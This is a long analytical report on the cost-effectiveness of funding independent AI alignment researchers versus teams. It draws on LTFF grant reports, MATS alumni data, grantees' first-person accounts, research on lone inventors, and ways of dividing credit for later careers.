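| Only a quarter of the team's value depends on the grant | 9% |
| Only a quarter of the independents' value depends on the grant | 36% |
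| Each independent costs $220,000, close to Wentworth's rate | 40% |
| The funder pays for teams at Apart's cost per person | 50% |

The 48% success rate in Nuño Sempere's audit would exceed most of these thresholds, but the audit covers more than research grants, and a grant can meet modest expectations without producing a useful result.

The last two rows of the table show how much the case for independents depends on price. A senior independent at $200,000 a year costs nearly as much as some salaried researchers, so the fund needs a good reason to think that person will do better alone. At Apart's rates, $1 million pays for eight people instead of three, so an independent has to succeed almost as often as a whole team.

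The value of c is the hardest to estimate. Thomas Larsen, who assessed Joseph Bloom's application in 2023, thought organisations were generally more productive places to work and encouraged Bloom to apply to them. He supported the grant because those jobs were scarce and Bloom might well not get one. If Bloom had got one, the stipend would have replaced a salaried post, and c could have been negative.

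Grants to organisations have a different problem. When Conjecture asked the LTFF for money to run a workshop in Japan, Parikh noted that an organisation with flexible funds can request money for its most attractive project and then spend what it saves on a weaker one. Partly for this reason, he valued the grant at about a quarter of what it might otherwise have been worth. Similarly, Townsend notes that other donors would often have paid for the projects that Longview Philanthropy's fund for larger projects supports.

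A more basic weakness of the model is that it treats every useful result as equally valuable. Suppose each stipend has a 10% chance of an ordinary result worth 1 and a 1% chance of an exceptional one worth 50. Leaving c aside, ten stipends are then worth 1 + 5 = 6 on average, against 1.8 for the team. Yet in 90% of cases none of the ten produces an exceptional result, and the funder gets about one ordinary result, which looks worse than the team. A funder that believes in hits-based giving should therefore expect its stipends to look like a mistake in most years. Such a funder is also very hard to distinguish from one that really is making a mistake, because measuring a 1% chance takes hundreds of grants, and the LTFF made 72 independent alignment awards in its best-documented year.

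### What funders have estimated

The LTFF rarely made explicit cost-effectiveness estimates. One manager guessed that he and his colleagues did so for 5% to 20% of grants. Another had estimated cost-effectiveness for whole classes of grants, including those to independent researchers, and then applied rules of thumb to individual cases.

A third manager described a quicker method. He asked how many "breakeven" grants, ones only just worth making, he would give up to fund the application in front of him. If a breakeven grant is a $40,000 stipend, Wentworth's $200,000 has to be worth more than five of them. The comparison is sensible and avoids putting a number on the value of research, but it counts only the grant money. It leaves out the five mentors that five newcomers would need and Wentworth would not.

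The method also depends on the manager's estimate of the breakeven grant, which changed with the fund's bank balance. The funding bar rose in 2023 but was back near its early-2023 level by spring 2024. The same stipend for the same research could therefore be poor value at one time and good value months later.

The fund's public case for small grants is also qualitative. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argues that other funders leave gaps because many stick to established research areas, accept applications only at certain times or avoid anything controversial. It asks for well over $1 million a year to fill these gaps, and concedes that a full argument would need cost-effectiveness analyses. If the fund is the only one willing to pay for a project, c is higher because the work would otherwise not happen. That doesn't raise p or V, and other funders may have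 passed on some of these projects for good reasons.

In November 2023, Townsend compared the LTFF, which made many small grants, with Longview's fund, which preferred larger projects that donors could easily understand. This is the closest thing to an outside comparison of small and large grants. He found no clear reason to give an extra dollar to one over the other. He spent little time on each fund and had no figures for results, so he could have detected only a very large difference.

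### What AI research agents change

AI agents that write code and run experiments affect both sides of the comparison. The clearest sign in the costs is that MATS fellows' computing budgets have overtaken their living stipends. In summer 2026, MATS budgeted 80 cents for computing per dollar of stipend. For the autumn, it offers $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 for computing, or $1.60 per dollar. Fellows can also spend the computing budget on training models, so the rise isn't all due to agents.

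An independent who spent $8,000 a month on computing would need $96,000 a year instead of the $10,000 assumed above, which would raise the full cost of the stipend from $100,000 to $186,000. The same $86,000 increase would raise the cost of a team member from $333,000 to $419,000. The independent would then cost 44% as much as the team member, up from 30%. With the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even success rate would rise from 18% to 27%. Heavy use of agents therefore favours independents only if it multiplies their chances of success by about one and a half times as much as it multiplies a team's.

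AI agents might make independent research cheaper. An independent researcher lacks colleagues who can write software, check an analysis or turn notes into a paper, and agents can do some of that work. In 2023 the LTFF paid $40,000 for forum posts to be turned into academic papers, which would now cost much less. Jonah Larson's tool for drafting TransformerLens adapters also saves labour. Teams that already have engineers gain less from agents.

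Other effects favour institutions. A laboratory pays only the running costs of its own models, while an independent researcher pays the public price. Someone also has to check what the agents produce, and experienced colleagues nearby can help with that. Checking may get harder as output grows, since one person can start more experiments in a day than they can properly examine.

Agents also change which grants are worth making. Much of what the LTFF funded in 2023–24 was well-defined experimental work on small public models, such as repeating a result on another network or extending a mentor's project. Agents are best suited to tasks like these, so a mentor may now prefer an agent to a newcomer on a $32,000 stipend. The value of training the newcomer would then have to justify more of the stipend. Theory like Wentworth's depends less on engineering, so agents should change its cost less.

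## Isolation, unfinished projects and drift: first-person accounts and studies of solo work

A stipend costs less than a salaried post partly because the grantee has no colleagues, manager or steady pay. Several grantees have published accounts describing unfinished projects, loneliness, months without income, and work that nobody else could check or use.

### What the grantees reported

Jay Bailey had been a software engineer for three and a half years and knew little about machine learning when the LTFF paid him to study alignment for six months. His application proposed 50%, 75% or 100% of his pay as a contractor, and the fund chose 75% and added money for tutors and computing. After five months he was accepted into MATS. He then took six months of funding for interpretability research but found that he was unsuited to it, as he explains in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*.

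*My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes the two months another LTFF grantee spent trying out different parts of the field. A software developer in southern Japan, whom Paul Christiano funded for nine months, wrote *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). The table also includes a visitor at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a grantee in Oxford, and the founder of Coordinal Research, who is a borderline case because he set up a company.

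| Grantee | Funding | Plan | Result | What the grantee credits or blames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey, first grant | 6 months at 75% of his former pay | Learn machine learning and alignment | Place on MATS | Tutors, early advice on what to skip |
| Bailey, second project | 6 months | Interpret decision transformers | Joint post, mostly his partner's analysis | Poor fit, not knowing how to start |
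| Cambridge visitor | 6 months, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group | Research on forecasting and new technologies | Met all five of his goals, won a funded doctorate | A welcoming group and a good supervisor |
| Oxford grantee | 6 months, £40,000 | Write up an alignment project | Writing stalled for months at the time of his account | Doubt that the work mattered |
| Two-month trial | 2 months | A week or two on each of several problems | Wanted to continue, but had no next grant | Working from home, then a shared office |
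| Developer in Japan | 9 months, about $5,000 a month | Software experiments on alignment proposals | Left the field in 2020 | Gaps in knowledge, few contacts, changing projects |
| Coordinal founder | $125,000 investment | Automate safety research | Wound down in 2026 | Too many jobs at once, showing nobody his work |

People who write such accounts are self-selected, and most of these six wrote about a period they had come to terms with. Bailey published his mistakes partly to correct a different bias. He argues that readers mostly see the field's more impressive results and mistake them for an average researcher's output.

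### Why projects go unfinished

The Oxford grantee asked for six months' salary at his previous job and received it in one payment. He knew that if he produced nothing by Christmas, the only penalty would be the loss of future grants. He had explained his ideas aloud dozens of times but couldn't write them down, because he didn't believe they would bring anyone closer to solving alignment. He organised a retreat instead, which at least gave him something measurable to do.

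In a university or company, other people usually need a project to be finished. A co-author wants the paper, a supervisor asks for the draft, or a conference sets a deadline. A stipend runs out on a fixed date whether or not the work is done, and the LTFF's progress reports were due only every six months, so someone on a six-month stipend could spend all the money before the first was due.

The last stage of a project, writing up the results, also seems to be the hardest to do alone. The two-month grantee found that experiments took less time than expected, while choosing the next step and writing up the results took much longer. Someone with no one waiting for the write-up can always start another experiment instead. The developer in Japan listed 23 possible research projects before settling on one in 2019. He later decided that he should have stayed in one area throughout, because each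 change of subject had meant rebuilding both his knowledge and his contacts.

Bailey struggled at the start of a project. He couldn't make himself put in the hours and blamed a general lack of discipline. Later he realised that he hadn't known how to begin. He often needed more information from his partner, Joseph Bloom, who had moved to Britain while Bailey stayed in Australia, but he didn't ask because he assumed that a cleverer person would manage without it. A manager in the same room might have spotted the problem in days.

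They solved it by dividing the work. Bloom listed engineering tasks that he wanted done but kept postponing, and Bailey did them. Bailey illustrates the benefit with an example in which Bloom is five times as fast as he is at research and twice as fast at engineering. An hour of Bailey's engineering then saves Bloom half an hour, in which Bloom can do as much research as Bailey would in two and a half hours. Bailey therefore contributes two and a half times as much by doing engineering as by doing research, a gain that someone working alone can't get.

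### Loneliness and gaps in pay

The Cambridge visitor had weekly meetings, a supervisor he praised and colleagues who listened to his problems. He still felt very lonely at times, because he had moved to a new city in winter and his few friends there were busy. He joined a card-game group, played role-playing games with colleagues and cycled for at least an hour a day. Having colleagues at an institution therefore does not always prevent loneliness, and someone who works from home near old friends may be less lonely than a visitor at a good university.

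Isolation can also make the next grant harder to get. According to John Wentworth's summary in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Oliver Habryka thought that an applicant for alignment research usually needed an unusually clear application, a reference from someone the fund's managers trusted, or good work online. The developer in Japan lived far from the main research centres and didn't want to move his family. When the LTFF and another fund rejected him in 2020, he thought this was partly because he had no close contacts who could persuade the managers of his potential.

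Short grants also make researchers reapply early. The LTFF's average wait was about two months in 2023, so someone on a six-month stipend had to apply again after four months to avoid a break in income, with only four months' work to show. The two-month grantee applied to Lightspeed Grants, another funder, after one month. The application failed, so the grantee signed up to deliver food while looking for another grant.

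Bailey decided in advance that he would leave the field if he couldn't find a job in it and two funding applications failed. The Coordinal founder had no such rule. He spent about $5,000 a month of his own savings while he waited on six-month grant cycles, without hearing from the funders in between. He now thinks a grant too small for its project may do more harm than good, because it pays for someone to keep trying but not for the work itself.

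No one seems to have surveyed the mental health of independent alignment researchers, so the nearest evidence comes from graduate students. *Work organization and mental health problems in PhD students* (Levecque, Anseel and colleagues, 2017) used a standard 12-question questionnaire to survey 3,659 doctoral students in Flanders. It classed 32% as at risk of a common psychiatric disorder, especially depression, a higher share than among other highly educated people. *Evidence for a mental health crisis in graduate education* (Teresa Evans and colleagues, 2018) reported moderate to severe anxiety in 41% of 2,279 graduate students, against 6% of the general population. The 41% figure is less reliable because the study recruited volunteers by email and social media, and students in distress may have been more likely to respond.

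These figures could be too high or too low for independents. A doctoral student has a supervisor, a department and several years of funding, which most grantees lack, but a grantee can stop after six months without giving up a degree. Levecque and colleagues linked poor mental health to having little control over one's work, and independents have a lot. The LTFF's managers believed that independents were worse off. Zhang and colleagues report that when the managers assessed a master's student in 2023, they judged the personal downsides of his course to be smaller than those of independent research, because universities offer more social support.

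### Drift

Drift happens when a researcher's questions and vocabulary move so far from everyone else's that nobody can tell whether the work is any good. Alignment research is prone to it because the field has no agreed methods. Wentworth compares the field to optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. He therefore advises independent researchers to spend much of their time explaining why they chose a problem and what they expect to find, with plenty of examples.

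Publishing on a forum doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the drift. According to Wentworth, experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them, because explaining what is wrong takes a lot of work. Someone whose post is ignored can't tell whether the idea was bad, the explanation was unclear or nobody suitable read it. In a comment on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a 50-year-old independent researcher warned newcomers that the forum's regulars prefer certain problems and styles, so even a good new idea may draw little response. Nuño Sempere had earlier found grantees' work that an outsider could hardly interpret.

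Software projects can drift too. The Coordinal founder spent more than a year building a system to run safety experiments automatically, and rarely thought it was ready to show. In February 2026 he asked a friend to try it, and the friend couldn't work out how to use it. By contrast, the system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, for about $30,000 of computing. He wished he had worked towards a public score like this six to ten months earlier, because other people could have understood it. He had worked with two co-founders, one after the other, over that period, so having a partner wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

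Bloom's decision to stop studying decision transformers shows how outside checks can work. A few months into his 2023 Manifund grant, he had published two posts that attracted little attention, and some researchers told him his slow progress might be a reason to change direction. He consulted Neel Nanda and the two regrantors who had provided most of the money, and all supported his moving to sparse autoencoders. The code he wrote for this work became SAELens. He left the earlier project unfinished, but he would have had less to show for the grant if he had completed it.

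### Studies of lone inventors and small teams

Singh and Fleming (2010) studied more than half a million patented inventions in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*. They found that lone inventors, especially those with no organisation behind them, were less likely to produce breakthroughs and more likely to produce very poor inventions. Teams were better at weeding out bad ideas and had more ideas to combine. The range of members' technical experience and the size of their outside networks explained part of the difference. These results count against the idea that people working alone fail more often but also have more great successes, which would make independents well suited to hits-based giving.

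This counts against the argument that solo work is a gamble with a higher upside, but patent evidence doesn't apply neatly to independent researchers. People who invent alone may differ from those who join teams in ways that patents don't record. Patents also name only the inventors, so a "lone" inventor may have had helpful colleagues, just as a grantee may have a mentor.

The effect of working alone also depends on the type of problem. In *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021) compared American utility patents, which cover how things work, with American design patents, which cover how things look, from 1985 to 2009. Working alone reduced the chance of a breakthrough for utility patents but had no clear disadvantage for design patents. They explain this by how easily people can divide an invention into parts. Among utility patents,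 lone inventors also did relatively better on inventions that were hard to divide, because teams lost time on coordination.

By this reasoning, independents should be at the greatest disadvantage in projects like Bloom's, which he could split into tasks for Bailey, and at the least in theoretical work like Wentworth's, where one person has to hold the whole argument in mind. But drift is also hardest to detect in theoretical work, so the smaller disadvantage may come with a higher chance of spending years on a mistake. Chan and colleagues found that lone inventors gained more than teams did from past collaboration, and that with this experience they could outperform teams on inventions that were hard to divide. A funder who accepts this finding would prefer to give solo stipends to people who have already spent time in a research group.

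Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) give more encouraging evidence in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They measured whether a work replaced what came before it or built on it:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the work but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If the numbers are 50, 30 and 20, D is 0.2, and the work has partly displaced its sources. If a is 30 and b is 50, D is −0.2, and readers treat the work as an addition to its sources.

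Average disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Single-author papers were as likely as papers from teams of five to be among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. This doesn't contradict Singh and Fleming, who compared how successful inventions were, not whether they displaced earlier ones.

A work that cites few sources can score highly on this measure without overturning anything, because later papers have fewer of its sources to cite alongside it. Many of the single authors in the sample must have been professors with salaries, students and nearby colleagues. The study is therefore evidence about small projects, but only weak evidence about people who work alone for months on a temporary income.

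### Work that no institution would start

Wentworth makes the best case for working independently, drawing on his own experience. In 2021 he was earning about $90,000 a year from grants, chose his own research agenda and spent about a day on each grant application. He argues that nobody yet knows the right way to think about alignment, so the field needs people who aren't committed to the strategies of existing organisations and senior researchers. He advises independent researchers to use knowledge that others in the field lack, which in his case was systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

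A company would have had little reason to hire someone to combine those subjects, and a junior academic would have struggled to publish the early, informal results. The fund also gave an anonymous researcher $17,000 to study the security of new biotechnology. Zhang similarly argued that this researcher could work discreetly, which is difficult in a university, where careers depend on publishing.

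Working independently doesn't guarantee original research. Wentworth quotes Adam Shimi's observation that most people who try to go in a new direction choose the same obvious one. One commenter on Wentworth's post preferred universities and companies, arguing that researchers who spend too long on broad agendas get little done and that a good supervisor from outside AI safety would help a newcomer more than independence would.

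A useful idea may not need an independent researcher to carry it out. The founder of Coordinal saw AI companies release their own versions of several tools he had built, including a program for managing many coding agents at once. He concluded that companies build most such tools anyway, and faster than an outsider can. This is a reason to fund independents for work with no commercial use, where a company is less likely to overtake them.

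### What people have tried

Shared offices have the clearest support in the accounts. The two-month grantee worked at home for the first month and at a desk in a local effective altruism office for the second, and thought the office made a great difference because the people there insisted on breaks, gave quick feedback and celebrated successes. Bailey met Bloom at the Lightcone offices in Berkeley. FAR AI's office had 40 members by the end of 2023. But the Oxford grantee had a desk two days a week in a building full of effective altruism organisations and still couldn't write, because his problem was doubt about his project rather than a lack of company.

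MATS extensions add a mentor and usually a group of peers. Nanda's supervision through MATS helped Bloom turn his new direction into experiments and then a paper plan. Bailey's first term at MATS went less well. His mentor's projects weren't ready when he arrived, and he spent time improving his mathematics although his strength was engineering. He had also applied to any mentor who might accept him, and now advises people to apply only when they know what they want to work on. Because MATS, like the LTFF, selects the people it supports, it is hard to tell how much the mentoring added.

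Others have organised their own groups. The developer in Japan ran a remote writing group for alignment researchers from late 2019, but left the field the following spring. AI Safety Camp's teams are larger and more formal, and its supporters disagree about how to judge them. In a discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one commenter doubted that the number of papers reflected the programme's quality. Another agreed and gave more weight to a survey of former participants, many of whom had liked the camp and stayed in the field. The second commenter also recalled that the organisers' records had omitted an LTFF grant to the commenter's team until someone pointed it out, so the camp's figures may be too low.

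Fiscal sponsors receive a grant and handle the administration for the person doing the work. AI Safety Support did this for part of Bailey's first grant, giving him a payment card for tutors and computing so that he didn't have to count the money as taxable income. Ashgro handled $121,575 for Robert Miles, of which $71,000 was his stipend and most of the rest paid for contractors. Sponsorship saves grantees time and tax, but it doesn't require anyone at the sponsor to read their research.

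Funders pay nothing while a researcher eases into the work before applying for a grant. Steven Byrnes wrote about alignment in his free time for about a year before he applied to the LTFF. The fund rejected him but told him what was missing, and someone passed his application to another funder, who paid him a few months later. He kept his full-time job until then, so he never went without an income, though he admits that doing both with children was exhausting. For people who leave a job to test themselves, Wentworth thought eight weeks was too short and suggested twelve to sixteen.

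Of the remedies that funders have rarely used, regular contact during a grant may be the cheapest. The Cambridge visitor sent his funder monthly updates that the grant didn't require, because they made him feel accountable. Bloom's regrantors could approve his change of direction while he still had money to spend on it. The LTFF made about 250 grants a year, so a one-hour call halfway through each would have taken about 250 hours a year, or about a twelfth of its staff's time.

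## Later careers and who gets the credit

A stipend that produces no paper may still have been worth paying if it started a career. EA Funds makes this claim for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), writing that many people and organisations received their first cheque from it. Testing the claim requires following grantees for years and deciding how much of their later work to credit to a grant that ended long before.

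### Where one group of grantees went

The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report is useful for tracing later careers because its list of grantees is short and they have had five years to settle. It names six people with grants for alignment research, two of whom, Turner and Elders, were paid as doctoral students. A seventh grantee received $33,000 to work on how AI systems learn from human preferences, but outsiders can't trace that person because the grant was anonymous.

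| Grantee | Grant | Last position traced | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner | $30,000 | Google DeepMind | 2025 |
| John Wentworth | $35,000 | Independent | 2025 |
| Marc-Everin Carauleanu | $2,491 | AE Studio, a software company with an alignment team | 2024 |
| Adam Shimi | $60,000 | Conjecture | 2022 |
| David Reber | $3,273 | Doctoral student at Columbia University | 2021 |
| Amon Elders | $250,000 | Offers from five doctoral programmes | 2021 |

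One of the six went to a leading AI laboratory, two to smaller companies and one to a university. One stayed independent, and one has no known position after the grant. None is known to have joined a government institute or left the field. These positions predate 2026, and some of the six have probably moved since. The least is known about Elders, who received two-thirds of the money.

The fund's other two reports from that year add at least ten people. Counting them, ten of the 16 were taking a degree or working in a university research group by the end of 2021, either during their grant or after it.

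Some of the ten show that a single grant may have little to do with a career. Reber's $3,273 paid for work with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, on a cautious design for a learning agent. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explain in *July 2021* that Reber had stopped by then and that the fund paid James Bernardi $28,320 to take over the project. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues list a new grant to Reber of $20,000, to free up time for reading about AI safety during his doctorate.

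Joe Collman stayed independent for longer. He received his third grant in July 2021, after finding a new problem in AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Adam Gleave, who assessed the application, normally expected a clear record of finished projects after several years of funding. Gleave gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was risky, but warned that he would look more closely at concrete output next time.

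### Four better-known careers

Neel Nanda went from Anthropic to independent work on TransformerLens, the reverse of the move funders usually describe, and then to Google DeepMind. No funder is on record for the months when he built the library, so grantmakers can claim little credit here.

Turner had much more support. Between 2019 and 2023 the LTFF approved $341,500 for him, covering his doctorate, his Berkeley fellowship and a year of independent work. Oregon State University and Berkeley also funded part of this period. He then joined Google DeepMind, where he has continued to work on alignment.

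Hoagy Cunningham received two LTFF grants totaling $55,923 and took part in MATS between them. He then joined Anthropic and kept working on sparse autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues write that they believe Anthropic hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders. They give no names or numbers, which suggests that the fund kept no systematic record of where its grantees went.

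Thomas Kwa moved to METR after his two LTFF grants and was first author of its 2025 study of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. That study is unrelated to his earlier paper on reward errors, so any credit the grants deserve for it would be for keeping him in the field or making him a better researcher.

These four are well known because they succeeded, so they can't stand for the average grantee.

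### What MATS reports about its alumni

MATS has published more about its alumni than the LTFF has about its grantees. In its advertisement for summer 2026, MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. In the version it sent to an academic mailing list, MATS adds that both figures cover only people who finished before 2025. MATS compiled these numbers itself and used them to recruit.

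Its internal analysis (MATS, 2026) is more cautious, and describes a survey from the third quarter of 2025, which 123 alumni chose to answer, as skewed towards engaged and successful people. The analysis is also inconsistent, since its table puts between 83% and 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while its summary gives 50 to 80% or more.

The answers depend heavily on who replies, as one cohort shows. In spring 2024, 36 people went on to a MATS extension, and in December MATS reported that 61% were working full-time on AI safety. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing doctorates, 17% had found no job and only 6% were at technical safety organisations. The later survey table has four people from this cohort, and all four gave an AI safety organisation as their employer. Some of the others may have found jobs in the meantime, but four replies are too few to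 tell.

The survey also asked how MATS had helped people. The most common answers were better research skills (32 mentions), a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21). A stronger CV helps its owner more than it helps the field. If MATS determines which of two capable applicants gets a post, the field gains only the difference in how well they would do the job.

### Three ways to assign credit

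Suppose a grantee does work worth half a unit during a one-year stipend, then spends ten years at a laboratory doing work worth one unit a year. A funder could claim credit in three ways.

The strictest method counts only what the grantee made during the grant, which gives 0.5. Anyone can check this figure, and it avoids claims about the distant future. But it makes nearly every study grant look worthless, since people produce little while learning a subject.

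The most generous way to assign credit is to count everything that followed, which gives 10.5. Funders do this when they list famous former grantees in appeals for donations. This count would be right only if the person would never have entered the field without the grant and nobody else could have done the work.

The remaining way to assign credit is to count the difference the grant made, which depends on what would have happened over the same eleven years without it.

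| Without the grant | Credit to the grant |
|---|---|
| The person never enters the field, and nobody replaces them | 10.5 |
| The same, but the laboratory hires someone 80% as good | 2.5 |
| The person joins the laboratory two years later than they could have | 1.5 |
| The laboratory hires the person at once | −0.5 |

A funder choosing its next grant needs to know whether past grantees would have had the same careers without the money. A list of alumni can't show this, but the applications sometimes contain a clue. Chad DeChant, a final-year doctoral student at Columbia, had changed to a supervisor who couldn't pay him, and $90,000 from the LTFF let him finish. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov received $85,530 to be more productive during his doctorate at Cambridge, and would probably have got his degree anyway.

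Gleave estimated the cost-effectiveness of grants of the second kind. He guessed that $20,000 a year would give a doctoral student two to eight extra productive hours a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. He was very keen to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time and leaned against paying $200. On this view, the fund gets credit for the extra hours, while most of the credit for the student's career goes to the student and the university.

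Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS, also prefers to describe the program as speeding up careers rather than converting people to the field. He thinks MATS participants should be compared with junior researchers who apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. Many LTFF grantees lived much like that, so part of the case for MATS is that it is better than a stipend alone.

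A randomised trial could test this. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, so it could choose at random among applicants near the cutoff and later compare the careers of those it accepted and rejected. Kidd has set out the case for such a trial. He also warns that any measure available within a few years may be misleading, because nobody can directly observe whether a researcher has reduced the risk of catastrophe.

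### Splitting credit between several parties

Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research. The ARM Fund, the LTFF's sister fund, lists his nine-month stipend for independent work among the grants its team recommended at the LTFF. MATS counts Apollo among the organisations its alumni have founded, and *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Kidd, introduces Hobbhahn as a MATS alumnus. AI Safety Camp has pointed to four of its alumni who work at Apollo. These claims can all be true, but a donor who adds them up will count Apollo several times.

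The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by dividing a total exactly. Each party's share is the amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose we measure the research produced by a funder, a mentor programme and a laboratory in arbitrary units. The funder alone produces 2, because a grantee can do some work unaided. The mentors alone produce 0, because nobody can afford to attend, and the laboratory alone produces 4 by hiring someone less prepared. The funder and mentors together produce 4, the funder and laboratory 8, and the mentors and laboratory 6. All three produce 12.

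| Order of joining | Funder adds | Mentors add | Laboratory adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder, mentors, laboratory | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Funder, laboratory, mentors | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mentors, funder, laboratory | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Mentors, laboratory, funder | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Laboratory, funder, mentors | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Laboratory, mentors, funder | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The averages add up to 12, the total amount of research. If each party instead claimed credit for the research that would not exist without it, the funder would claim 6, the mentors 4 and the laboratory 8, for a total of 18.

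If a second funder would have paid the same stipend, removing either funder would change nothing, so each would have made a difference of zero by that measure, although one of them had to pay. The Shapley value gives each of them about 1.7. The Long-Term Future Fund came closer to this situation over its lifetime. It had few rivals in 2017, but by its closing statement in 2026 it could point to several funders with large programmes of career-transition grants.

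Nuño Sempere made a rough allowance for other funding when he evaluated Robert Miles's videos in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He put their cost at about 7 cents a view, then noted that Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the fund couldn't take all the credit. He guessed that 30 cents a view would be more accurate, and still cheap.

The division of credit is only as reliable as its inputs, which are invented in this example. For a real career, somebody would have to estimate seven outcomes, six of which never happened. The result also depends on which parties are included. The example leaves out the researcher, who would deserve a large share, and the university that taught them. Even a fair division of past credit doesn't tell a funder whether to make the next grant. The difference that grant would make is still a better guide.

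### Did the grants staff the AI companies?

All these methods assume that the later work does good. Some people in the field think that companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind are racing to build dangerous systems, and that when a grantee joins one, donors have paid to train someone who helps build them. In 2023 a LessWrong reader wrote that they would have given the LTFF $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not worried that AI safety was in effect a front for advancing AI.

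Linchuan Zhang acknowledged that some grantees went on to the laboratories and that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants well. He believed, weakly to moderately, that safety work at a large laboratory was good or even excellent, but he opposed taking other jobs there. People often defend those jobs as a way to gain experience, and he replied that they could gain nearly as much working on advertising at Google or collision detection at Tesla. He also worried about how a company's incentives change its employees' beliefs.

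Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who worked at ARC Evals, the group that became METR, answered the objection more directly. He argued that the community's contributions to more powerful AI had come overwhelmingly from people who set out to build it, and that GPT-3 did not come out of alignment research. He allowed one exception, some early applied work on training models with human feedback. He guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that only touches on it, so safety work should speed up AI far less than it improves safety.

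Chan also suspected that a lack of grants was sending more researchers to Anthropic than grants would have. In 2023 the LTFF was, in his view, almost the only funder of independent alignment research, and it was short of money. He knew of people interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams, which make the models more powerful, because they wanted some security and work close to safety, and those were the jobs they could find. Chan had turned down an offer from Anthropic the previous December.

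The two sides are counting different things. For example, four of ten applicants might later join laboratories if funded, all on safety teams, while three might join at once if not funded, two of them on capabilities teams. A critic would count four former grantees at the laboratories. By Chan's reasoning, the grants added one person to the companies' staff but kept two people out of capabilities work, which he thought harmful. Nobody has the real figures, which would have to include the rejected applicants.

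Chan based his argument on a few acquaintances and on conditions in 2023. Another manager agreed with him while money was tight and the fund was mostly paying people a laboratory might otherwise have hired. If the fund could afford to lower its bar, this manager still wanted to pay promising newcomers to learn, but expected those grants to carry a higher risk of speeding up AI.

The known careers fit Chan's account slightly better than the critic's, since Turner, Cunningham and Nanda all went into alignment or interpretability at their companies. But that would not reassure critics who think safety staff help a company sell its models or make it look more responsible than it is.

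Employees of AI companies may soon fund independent researchers. The LTFF's closing statement describes funders working out how to spend billions of dollars that these employees are expected to give away. Stipends from those gifts could still let researchers work outside the companies, but the donors' ability to pay them would depend on how well the companies had done financially.

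## What became of the new funding channels of 2023

Until November 2022, people seeking stipends for alignment research could also apply to the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund collapsed with the exchange. In *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, Skoglund and Jona (2023) describe a dramatic fall in money for reducing long-term risks. They thought some of the remaining funders, notably Open Philanthropy, were held back more by a shortage of staff than of money.

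Public interest in the dangers of AI rose sharply in early 2023, and applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), itself short of cash, had quadrupled since 2020. Skoglund and Jona counted five new grantmaking bodies that year, four of which focused on AI or the long-term future: Lightspeed Grants, Manifund's regranting programme, the Nonlinear Network and the Foresight AI Fund. In December OpenAI added its Superalignment Fast Grants.

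### Lightspeed Grants

Oliver Habryka started Lightspeed after more than five years of grantmaking at the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He thought application forms were needlessly complicated and answers came too slowly. He also wanted to end "donor chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will pay first. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (Habryka, 2023), he promised a form that took one or two hours to fill in and an answer within 60 days. Tallinn was the main funder, and about five evaluators judged the applications.

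Applicants could also ask for an answer within 14 days, and more than 200 did. On 29 July, three weeks after the deadline, Lightspeed told them that the period for fast grants had ended and that they would hear in mid-August with everyone else.

The round totaled $9.62 million, almost twice the $5 million Habryka had planned (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The fund lists 95 grants, most with only a short label. Judging by the labels, 24 awards totaling $2.0 million, or 21% of the round, went to named individuals for technical alignment research or study. Including four awards with vaguer labels, such as $96,000 for "Freestyle Research", would raise the share to 26%. Leaving out the six awards above $100,000, some of which may have paid for small teams, would lower it to 9%.

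Even 21% is far below the 59% of its listed money that the LTFF gave to independent alignment work in 2023–24. But Lightspeed was a large round, so the $2.0 million it gave to this work was about three-quarters of the LTFF's $2.7 million. Its median award, about $61,000, was nearly twice the LTFF's. None of the 24 received money from the SFF's own round, which ran alongside Lightspeed and funded organisations.

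Lightspeed funded fewer new people than these sums suggest. Three of the 24 share surnames with LTFF grantees (Dupuis, Monson and Bloom). The $52,000 for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study" almost certainly went to Joseph Bloom for his work on decision transformers. He also received money from the LTFF and Manifund, so three funders can claim some credit for SAELens, although none of them had planned to pay for it.

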